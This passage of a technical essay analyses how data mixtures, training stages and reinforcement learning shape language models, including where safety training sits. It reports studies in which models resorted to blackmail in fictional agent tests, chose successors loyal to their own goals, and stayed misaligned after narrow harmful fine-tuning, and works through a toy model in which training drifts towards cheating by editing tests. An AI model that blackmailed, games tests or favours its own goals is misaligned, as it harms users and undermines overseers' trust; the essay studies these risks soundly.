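| Mathematics | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agent | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,700 |

The way the code averages the loss determines which column holds the coefficients. Mathematics counts about twice as much as general agent data if the code averages over all the trained tokens in a batch, but about a third as much if it first averages within each answer. One of the bugs that Limozin and colleagues found averaged the loss within small batches first, which moved the weights part of the way from the first rule to the second.

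Token counts only approximate a source's influence on training. A token the model already predicts with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, so a source full of predictable text has less influence than a less predictable source with the same number of tokens.

**Repeated data.** A small source with a large share has to repeat. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, write the number of repetitions as

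$$r = \frac{w\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{source}}}$$

where $D_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tokens in the whole run and $D_{\text{source}}$ is the number of different tokens in the source. They treat the repeated source as worth this many fresh tokens:

$$D_{\text{source}}\Big(1 + r_1\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\big)\Big)$$

The constant $r_1$, fit to training runs, sets how quickly repeated data loses value. If $r_1$ were 10, four passes over the source would be equivalent to 3.6 passes' worth of fresh data, twenty passes to 9.5, and forty passes to 10.8. Doubling the source's share, from twenty passes to forty, would then increase its effective size by only about 14%.

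In more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, the best number of repetitions of the scarce source reached 15 to 20. That is well above the usual rule of about four for training on a single source, probably because the rest of the mixture keeps supplying fresh text. With more repetition, the loss on the scarce source began to rise. The number of repetitions determined when this happened, not the source's share of the mixture. For 50 million tokens of German text, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model of 539 million parameters. The larger model trained for about five times as long, so both shares amount to roughly 20 repetitions. A reviewer who knows a source's share but not its size can't tell whether more of it would have helped.

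GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal scores, so a prompt's influence depends on how often the model solves it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $N$ attempts has mixed scores with probability $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$. Suppose a stage draws equally from three sets of prompts and makes eight attempts at each prompt.

| Success rate on the set | Groups with mixed scores | Share of all mixed groups |
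|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 99% | 71% |
| 95% | 34% | 24% |

The configuration file would list three equal shares. The effective weights also change during training, because a set's success rate can rise from 50% to 95% as the model improves. Amazon's developers removed prompts that the model always solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. This avoids wasted computation but makes the remaining data depend on the checkpoint used for filtering.

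Other methods give difficult prompts more attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) compares two ways of giving each prompt a weight of $1/p$. The first applies the whole weight through the number of attempts, and the second splits it evenly between the number of attempts and the size of the gradient. The average reward per prompt was similar, but difficult prompts came to dominate the batches under the first method.

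### Mixing laws

Mixture weights would be easier to interpret if one could predict what a change in them does. Data mixing laws are formulas that predict the loss on each source from the shares of all the sources. To fit one, developers train many small models on different mixtures and measure each model's loss on held-out text. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, list several such formulas, including

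$$L_i \approx c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,w_j\Big)$$

The constant $t_{ij}$ describes how source $j$ affects the loss on source $i$, and it is negative if source $j$ helps. With 17 sources, this law has 323 constants to fit.

Dai and Zheng tested the laws on 64 models, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. They fitted each law to some of the models and predicted the losses of the others. The average error was 7.0% for the exponential law above, 2.2% for the best earlier law and 1.5% for their own, which has 85 constants. An error of 1.5% is small next to the effects developers look for. In Liu and colleagues' mid-training experiments, for example, adding code or mathematics lowered the loss on those subjects by 10% to 13%.

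Their law also helps to explain why the shares matter. It has the form

$$L_i \approx c_i\,x_i^{-b_i} + A_i\,(D\,w_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

where $x_i$ is the part of the network's capacity that goes to source $i$, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E_i$ is a loss that no amount of training removes. In the first term, the sources compete for capacity, and training divides it so as to minimize $\sum_i w_i c_i x_i^{-b_i}$. The mixture weights are coefficients in that sum. The second term is noise, which shrinks as the model sees more text from the source.

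If only capacity mattered, a developer minimizing a weighted sum of losses should use those weights as the shares. Because of the noise term, the best mixture gives extra weight to sources that are harder to learn, so a reviewer can't infer from a 30% share of mathematics that the developer gave mathematics 30% of the importance. The developer's priorities belong to a second, outer objective, which the developer used to choose the shares in the objective that training optimized.

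A reviewer also cannot judge a source by its share alone, because its value depends on the rest of the mixture. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) reanalysed 512 tiny models trained on mixtures of the same kind, using a formula with a term for every pair of sources. Several sources that looked weak on their own lowered the loss when combined with others, especially web text. The resulting model's loss is not a simple function of the mixture weights, even though the training loss is a simple weighted sum.

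### Why small mixture experiments can mislead

Developers usually choose a mixture by running small experiments and hope it will also be the best at full scale. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show in *Repetition Mismatch* how badly this can fail when one source is scarce. They mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with a large web crawl and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia text. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 85% web text and 15% Wikipedia.

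An experiment with a sixteenth of the full run's tokens pointed to training on Wikipedia alone, although the right share of web text for the full run was 85%. Wikipedia alone was a sensible choice at the smaller scale because the short run would have gone through the articles only twice, whereas the full run would have gone through them 32 times.

The remedy is to shrink the dataset along with the run. With a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of the articles, each article repeats as often as it would at full scale, and the error fell to 0.10. Longer experiments without this correction also found the right mixture, and four of them together gave a better prediction than the corrected one, but they used 94% as many tokens per mixture as the full run. The correction made the prediction worse for the smallest model, of 30 million parameters, which needed about 24 repetitions at full scale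 and had too little distinct text in the reduced dataset.

The best mixture for the 1.17-billion-parameter model repeated the Wikipedia articles about five times, far fewer than the 15 to 20 repetitions that Sedova and colleagues found best. The two results are compatible because the best number of repetitions grows with the length of training, and Zhou and colleagues' runs were short for models of this size. In Dai and Zheng's law, the best mixture also shifts as the model and the dataset grow, even without repetition. In one of their tests, a mixture adjusted for a 700-million-parameter model beat the best mixture for a 200-million-parameter one. Small-scale experiments are therefore weak evidence about the final model unless the developer controlled for repetition and tested more than one scale.

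### The compute given to each stage

A stage's length also acts somewhat like a coefficient. In the one-parameter example in the previous section, a stage's weight was the share of the gap it closed, and that share grows with the number of steps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this under controlled conditions in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

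To compare the two stages, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Mid-training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about 10: 2 to generate the token, 2 to run the reference model and 6 to update the policy. For $N$ problems with $k$ attempts each and $T$ tokens per attempt, the equivalent is

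$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,k\,T$$

With 6 attempts of 2,048 tokens, 100 steps on 1,024 problems each cost as much as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

The best division of computation depended on the test. First-try accuracy was highest with 20% of the computation for reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and with 80% on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which no stage had covered. When one success in 128 attempts was enough, reinforcement learning alone did best on the hardest problems once the budget was large. The loss, the reward and the kinds of problems were the same in all these comparisons, so a reviewer who has only the list of stages would miss the difference.

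A stage's compute budget can't be converted exactly into a coefficient of the objective, as a mixture weight can. Two stages with equal budgets can have very different effects, depending on their order, learning rates and the curvature of their losses. The experiments also used tiny models on artificial problems, and the best percentages for a large model may be quite different.

Developers can use a stage's budget to limit the influence of a reward they don't trust. After SFT, Rufus-Air went through seven stages of reinforcement learning, starting with automatic checks of mathematics and code and ending with a preference reward for open-ended answers. Chang and colleagues chose this order partly to give the model less time to learn to exploit an unreliable reward. They also point out that this order doesn't protect earlier gains. The score on a software-repair test fell from 67.8% after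 the coding-agent stage to 65.6% at the end.

### Data that decides what a later reward can teach

A mixture weight in one stage can determine whether a reward in a later stage has any effect. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on arithmetic stories about zoos, with 2 to 20 operations, and added a small share of stories about schools, all with two operations. They then used zoo and school problems of every length equally in reinforcement learning. The models learned to solve long school problems, even those with 20 operations, when school stories made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

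The 1% threshold does not hold in general. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school stories covered all lengths, and the skill then carried over even if reinforcement learning contained no school problems. The content of the rare examples seems to matter as much as their number.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured such a threshold more closely. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games they had generated, so they knew exactly how often each behaviour occurred in the data. In a typical game, a key opens a chest on 80% of attempts. In 5% of cases, the lock has changed and only another tool can open the chest. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better bet.

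They varied how often the corpus showed a switch at that point, then ran the same reinforcement learning with the same reward. When a switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, the model learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, the model learned to switch in none of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, the models kept winning with the key, and the reward reduced the small probability of switching by a quarter to a half.

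One number, which the researchers calculated before training, predicted the outcome well. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

$$G = \sum_j \big[1 - (1-q_j)^N\big]$$

The sum is over all groups in the run, $N$ is the number of attempts in each group, and $q_j$ is the probability that, before reinforcement learning, a single attempt by the model at problem $j$ switches and wins. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

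The number of attempts was a much weaker predictor. Nine of 10 runs learned to switch with 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with the same number in groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems, and the lock had changed in about 20 of those.

A longer reinforcement learning stage can make up for rarer data in the corpus. For the switch that occurred in 1 of 232 decisions, the researchers gave ten runs four times the original budget and another ten runs eight times. Fifteen of these 20 runs learned to switch, and the formula had predicted 15.1. By the same formula, a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer. The corpus share and the reinforcement learning budget are therefore partly interchangeable here, though they are set in different stages and probably by different teams.

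These models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to the puzzle and training settings. With a KL penalty, for instance, runs needed about one and a half times as many. I expect the pattern to hold more widely, since it follows from how GRPO works, but nobody has yet tested the count on a large model.

 Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues took a first look at the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which could not yet play whole games reliably enough for the experiment.

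The effect was also nearly all-or-nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. Near the threshold, two runs with identical settings can therefore produce quite different models, and no composite objective with fixed coefficients would describe both.

### When a change of weights does as much as a change of loss

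Changing the loss is equivalent to changing the data mixture when the new loss only reweights the sources. In the example with bulleted lists, multiplying the loss on source A by four leads to the same optimum as raising its share from 50% to 80%. A reviewer who requires approval for every change to the loss should therefore require it for changes to the mixture too.

Changing the weights can only move the model's behaviour within the range its sources cover. In that example, the best model writes lists between 20% and 90% of the time, whatever the shares. A later stage that gives lists a reward of 1, with $\beta = 0.25$, would raise the rate from 55% to 99% at its optimum. To get behaviour outside the sources' range, a developer has to change the loss or find different data.

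Mixture weights can matter more than the loss when a behaviour is rare. In the puzzle experiments, the reward was identical throughout, and whether reinforcement learning strengthened or weakened one behaviour depended on how often it appeared in the corpus. Similarly, in the larger models of Bansal and colleagues, reinforcement learning's ability to keep up with SFT on competition problems depended on the extra mathematics text in pretraining.

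Even a large change in the mixture weights may have little effect when the model can tell the sources apart and has enough capacity and training to fit them all. The same is true of changing the weight of a source that already repeats dozens of times, or of reinforcement learning prompts that the model always or never solves.

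## Where safety training sits in the sequence

Developers can add safety training at any stage, and the stage determines which part of the composite objective it changes. In the additive formula for KL-penalized stages, safety data in pretraining changes the starting policy $\pi_0$, while safety rewards in reinforcement learning and preference pairs about harmlessness add terms to the sum of rewards. Refusal examples in SFT change the distribution of example answers that the model learns to imitate.

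### The forms of safety training

In pretraining, developers can delete harmful documents, rewrite them to explain the danger, or add new documents. In the earlier example of a question with a guess, a correct answer and a refusal, the base model refused 10% of the time and the final model 15%. If different pretraining text had raised the base model's refusal rate to 20%, the final model would refuse 28% of the time. Raising the safety reward from 1 to about 1.16 would have had the same effect. A change to the starting policy therefore passes through KL-penalized stages in full, but a small reward in a later stage can cancel it.

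In SFT, safety training enters as a share of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reproduces the composition of Olmo 3's public post-training data, in which safety makes up about 110,000 of 2.15 million SFT conversations (5%) and 27,000 of 260,000 preference pairs (10%). The share probably matters little for openly harmful requests, which a model can tell apart from other prompts. It probably matters more for borderline requests, which can occur in both the safety data and the general data. Suppose borderline requests are equally common in both, and the example answers refuse 70% of them in the safety data and 5% in the general data. A 5% share of safety data then leads to a refusal rate of 8% on these requests, and a 20% share leads to 18%.

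The content of the examples can matter more than their share. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an unethical way to reach its goal. This lowered the rate of blackmail, sabotage and similar behaviour in tests from 22% to only 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also reasoned about the ethics of the choice.

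Preference pairs about harmlessness affect the reward model, which often combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one score. In reinforcement learning, developers can add a separate safety reward and choose what it scores. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which a judge model scores both the written reasoning and the final answer, because rewarding only safe answers may leave unsafe reasoning in place.

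### Starting at different points in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when the safety interventions began. They used a language model to rewrite harmful passages to include an explanation of the risks, and turned the most harmful ones into requests paired with refusals. In some runs they also inserted a special tag at random positions in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the tag near such content.

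The interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, the models trained only on text rated as safe, so a later start meant a longer period of filtering. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout.

Sam and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, for two ways of generating text. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to continue with the harm tag, so it tests how well a developer can steer the model towards safe answers.

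| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on maths | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with optimized suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences were clearest after the maths fine-tuning, a single pass over grade-school problems. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues name 20% as the best starting point in one part of their paper and 0% or 20% in another, so the two were probably close. The base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks were between 35.6% and 37.2%, and the model with the earliest start scored highest.

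An earlier start also meant more safety data, since the interventions covered 600 billion tokens in one run and 240 billion in another. Sam and colleagues note that more of this data did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. However, they seem to have pretrained only one model for each setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) kept the amount of data constant. One model was trained on misaligned examples at a steady rate during pretraining, and another at an increasing rate. After fine-tuning on aligned examples, the two models' ordinary outputs were similar, but the second model was more robust in targeted tests. A composite objective with one weight per data source would be identical for both models.

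### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues studied the effect of training on text about how AI systems behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For one model, they used a list of terms to find documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents from the corpus. For other models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses either the aligned or the misaligned action.

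Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after identical SFT and DPO. For the last column, the model received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | With the instruction |
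|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AI added in the last billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AI added in the last billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Much of the benefit of the aligned documents survived post-training. Adding them throughout the base model's training lowered its odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of 8. That factor would have stayed at 8 if post-training had consisted only of KL-penalized stages that reached their optimum, and it would have fallen to 1 if an SFT stage had covered these questions and converged. After post-training, the factor was between 3.5 and 4.9, depending on the instruction. Removing text about AI had a smaller effect, and its advantage shrank from 14 points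 to between 4 and 10.

When Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining, the model ended up better after post-training than the one trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. Adding similar documents in the last billion tokens made the final model worse.

Some of the test questions closely matched the synthetic documents. On questions without matching documents, the aligned documents still lowered the post-training rate from 29.2% to 9.6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But the published 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 15.2% on the main questions, about as well as the models with added documents, so other parts of a training recipe may matter just as much. Post-training in this experiment included no reinforcement learning.

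The benefit persisted after further fine-tuning on 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice and Python data. The aligned documents did not consistently protect against fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, which made all the models broadly misaligned. They also lowered average capability scores by 2 to 4 points.

### Rewarding beneficial traits in reinforcement learning

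*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) replaced 5% of the data in a realistic reinforcement learning mixture with synthetic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, each with its own grading criteria. The trait rewards therefore had a weight of roughly 0.05 in the stage's objective.

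A baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computation, but used only standard data. The model with trait data scored better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health that its developers had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. On the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the average gain was only 3.6 points.

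Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The benefit therefore came from the reward, and a reviewer who saw only the data mixture could not have told the two models apart.

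The trait reward affected behavior well beyond the prompts where it was applied. When all the trait data came from health conversations, the model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score on a test of avoiding cheating at impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The additive formula treats each prompt separately, so it would have predicted no change.

Training on all the traits also made the model somewhat more cautious. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. The extra refusals do not explain most of the gains, since the model still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions that both models answered.

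To test whether the improvement would last, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. They did the same to a model from before reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model with trait rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
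| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait rewards barely protected the medical answers that the harmful training targeted, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the limited spread might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the trait rewards. They would have to give the baseline with standard rewards the same harmful training to settle this.

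### Early, late or throughout

The main argument for early safety training is that later stages cannot cover every situation. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they worked as agents with tools. Almost all of their harmlessness training had used chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI. In an experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs. After ordinary chat fine-tuning, the model's blackmail rate was 19% instead of 65%.

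That is a good reason to add safety data before post-training, but not necessarily at the start of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned documents only in the last billion tokens worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and used about a tenth of the synthetic text. Sam and colleagues found that starting earliest did not produce the safest base models under ordinary sampling. The type of document also matters. In Tice and colleagues' smaller models, fictional stories about good AIs helped much less than documents about specific high-stakes decisions.

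Late safety training is cheaper to revise, can address problems that capability training introduced, and benefits from the last stage's strong influence on the model. But it may only hide a problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful data and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard tests, but a GPT-4o model still gave them 0.41% of the time when prompts resembled the earlier harmful data. Mixing the harmful and harmless data in one stage also hid the problem from standard tests. According to *ThinkSafe* (2026), restoring a reasoning model's safety can also reduce its reasoning ability, which some researchers call a "safety tax".

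Safety training throughout the sequence has the best support so far. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents, SFT and reinforcement learning added up, and that the early gains persisted through reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, so it was an easy test of persistence. The OpenAI study is more informative about ordinary pipelines because 95% of its data served other purposes, but it did not vary the earlier stages. None of these experiments compared early, late and continuous safety training using the same amount of safety data, so the advantage of continuous training may partly come from the extra data.

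### When safety training comes last

If safety training comes last, a reviewer should ask which earlier data or rewards could have taught the model harmful behaviour. Good results on standard tests are weak evidence that none did, so the developer should also test safety on prompts that resemble the earlier data in format and subject.

The reviewer also needs to know how similar the safety tests are to the safety training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios much like their blackmail test, and the measured blackmail rate fell without a matching improvement in a broader audit. A test that wasn't used to design the training data is much better evidence.

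The effect of safety training also depends on whether its data cover the ways people will use the model. When Anthropic added tool definitions and more varied instructions to its harmlessness training, behaviour in the agentic tests improved faster, even though the training tasks never required the tools. Finally, the reviewer should compare capability scores and refusals of harmless requests before and after the safety stage, and check which reference model the stage's KL penalty uses.

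### When capability training follows safety training

In the additive formula, a later stage changes the odds of refusing a request only if it rewards refusing and complying differently. A stage that rewards completed tasks does this whenever its prompts include a harmful task, because a refusal earns nothing. Suppose a model refuses such a task 99% of the time after safety training. If completing it earns a reward of 1, the refusal rate at the optimum falls to 64% with $\beta = 0.25$ and below 1% with $\beta = 0.1$. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the stage contains tasks that the model ought to refuse, and what reward a refusal earns.

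Training on harmless data can still weaken safety, but the effect seems to depend on the type of training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that SFT and preference-based reinforcement learning on new tasks typically make models less safe, while RLVR maintained or improved safety on five adversarial benchmarks. *ThinkSafe* gives a less favorable account of reasoning training in general, citing a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety.

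*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also derives upper limits on the loss of safety under a KL constraint. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, shows how such a limit can work. For any one prompt,

$$\big|P_{\text{after}}(\text{refusal}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{refusal})\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{after}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{before}})}$$

If the divergence is 0.02, the refusal rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. But the divergence must be measured on harmful requests, and a training log for a maths stage records it only on maths problems. The divergence can also exceed 2 for long answers, and the inequality then puts no limit on the change.

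The developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests on the final checkpoint, including tests with tools if the model will use them. If the results are worse than before the capability stage, the developer can mix safety data into that stage, as OpenAI did with its 5%, or add another safety stage at the end. Customers who fine-tune the model after release add another capability stage, so the reviewer should also ask for safety results after harmless fine-tuning.

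## What reinforcement learning strengthens without being told to

Reinforcement learning affects a model in ways that a reviewer could not work out from even a complete list of rewards, weights and penalties. A reward that scores only outcomes gives the same score to every route that leads to the same outcome. For example, a program that passes its unit tests earns the same reward whether the model understood the bug or half remembered someone else's fix, and regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning. The starting policy and chance then determine which of the equally rewarded routes the model ends up taking.

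### How the likelier of two equal methods pulls ahead

A toy model shows the effect of the starting policy. It has one adjustable number $\theta_i$ for each way $i$ of handling a task, and it turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

If method $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Training follows the slope of this average, which gives the update

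$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

with learning rate $\eta$. The factor $r_i - \bar r$ is the method's advantage over the model's current average. The factor $\pi_i$ is there because the model has to use a method before training can reinforce it.

Suppose methods A and B earn the same reward $r$ and a third option, failing, earns less. The logarithm of the odds of A over B is $\theta_A - \theta_B$, and it changes at the rate

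$$\eta\,(\pi_A - \pi_B)(r - \bar r)$$

The second bracket is positive as long as the model sometimes fails. If A starts out more likely than B, the first bracket is positive too, so the odds move further towards A. This makes the first bracket larger, so B can never become as likely as A.

The effect can be large. For example, a model might initially fail 90% of the time, use method A 6% of the time and use method B 4% of the time. With small training steps, $e^{-\theta_B} - e^{-\theta_A}$ stays constant, so the success rate determines the mix of A and B, whatever the size of the reward.

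| Success rate | Successes that use A | Successes that use B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 92% | 8% |

The additive formula for KL-penalized stages instead multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so at the optimum the split is still 60 to 40. A reviewer who applies that formula to a stage without a penalty, or to one that stopped early, would miss the shift towards A.

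Chance also affects real training, because each update uses a limited number of rollouts. If A and B both start at 5% and the model makes eight attempts at each problem, 57% of these groups of eight contain at least one success. In 82% of the groups with a success, only one of the two methods appears, and the update reinforces that one. Early luck can therefore give one method a lead that later updates extend. Large batches and a low learning rate reduce this effect, but they don't remove the advantage of a method that was more likely from the start.

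A network's answers all share parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measured this effect among a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct answers to competition maths problems. Reinforcing an answer tended to strengthen others that used the same method, and had a weak or negative effect on those that used a different one. Treating a method as a single unit is therefore a reasonable simplification, at least for that model.

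They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two of its variants will with high probability concentrate nearly all of the probability for a question on one solution method. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy on competition problems rose and then dropped abruptly under all five training recipes they tried. Other solution methods became harder and harder to elicit by prompting. These results fit the theory, although a sudden collapse late in training can have other causes.

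One of the five recipes included a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues show that a fixed penalty cannot prevent concentration when the best method's lead in reward is large compared with $\beta$, because the odds in the closed-form solution depend on the lead divided by $\beta$. If methods have exactly equal rewards, the penalty preserves their relative proportions, provided training reaches the optimum.

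### When cheating pays slightly more

The same toy model can describe a choice between honest work and cheating. Suppose honest work solves 80% of tasks, so its average reward is 0.8. Cheating, for example by editing the tests, always earns 1, and failing earns 0. At the start, the language model fails 90% of the time, works honestly 9% of the time and cheats 1% of the time.

The average reward is then 0.082. The update to the honest option is proportional to $0.09 \times 0.718$, or 0.065, and the update to cheating to $0.01 \times 0.918$, or 0.009. Cheating has a higher reward, but the honest option is nine times as common, so its update is about seven times as large and training looks entirely successful for a while.

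The advantage of honest work works out as

$$0.8\,\pi_{\text{fail}} - 0.2\,\pi_{\text{cheat}}$$

It turns negative once failures are less than a quarter as common as cheating. From then on, failing less would add almost no reward, and the remaining way to earn more is to replace honest work with cheating. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no failures left, cheating takes about 2,700 updates to grow from 1% to 50%, or about 25,000 if it starts at 0.1%. In this model, a better starting policy delays cheating roughly in proportion to how rare it makes cheating, but does not prevent it if training continues long enough.

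A KL penalty would change that conclusion. At the optimum, the odds of cheating over honest work are the reference model's odds times $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If the reference model cheats in 1% of its successes, the optimal model cheats in 2.7% of its own with $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6% with $\beta = 0.02$.

When batches are small, a model that happens to sample a few cheats in its first updates can learn to cheat, even if training from the same starting policy would lead to honest behavior on average.

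The toy model probably exaggerates how completely cheating takes over. The 0.8 is an average over tasks, but a real language model can behave differently on different tasks. On the 80% of tasks it can solve, cheating earns no more reward than honest work, so honest work remains more likely, as it was at the start. Cheating earns more reward only on the other 20%. A capable model might therefore learn to cheat only on tasks it can't solve, unless cheating spreads from those tasks to the others. Whether it spreads depends on how the network generalizes, which the toy model leaves out because it has only one task.

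### The same behaviour with different reasons

The two methods in the table can also stand for two motives, where A is a wish to help the user, B is a wish for a high score, and both lead to the same behaviour on every training task. A motive's reward is the average reward of the behaviour it produces, so the two motives earn equal reward and the table applies unchanged. If the model starts with A ahead by 60 to 40, training widens the lead to 92 to 8, and if B starts with the same lead, B finishes ahead by 92 to 8. The two runs have identical reward curves, so a reviewer could not use them to tell the models apart. The models behave differently only where the motives call for different actions, such as when no one is scoring.

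The starting mix of motives comes from pretraining, SFT and any earlier reinforcement learning. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, exploration also determines which motives are ever tested against the reward. The puzzle experiments showed the same limit for actions, where the model didn't learn a rare behaviour because it hardly ever tried it.

Hidden motives may cause less trouble than the toy model suggests. A motive that conflicts with the task will probably cause a worse answer now and then during training. It then leads to slightly less reward than a helpful motive does, so training favors the helpful one, even if the conflicting motive starts out strong. Training doesn't weaken a motive to score well in this way, because the model best satisfies that motive by behaving as the grader wants.

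All of this assumes, as a modelling choice, that a network contains something like a set of separate motives whose strengths training adjusts. Nobody has shown that large models work this way. Still, the toy model shows that quite different networks can fit the same full list of rewards and the same perfect reward curve.

### Traits that rise along with reward

To find out what a real training run strengthened, a reviewer needs a quantity they can measure on a network. The Price equation provides one. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how a trait's average value changes between generations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives the same equation for a model before and after a training update.

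Let $s$ be an answer's score on some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which the update multiplied that answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The covariance and the average are taken over answers from the model before the update. The selection term is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to have more of the trait. The transmission term accounts for $\Delta s$, the change in a fixed answer's score. It is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. It can be nonzero for a trait inside the network, such as the strength of an internal signal while the model processes the answer.

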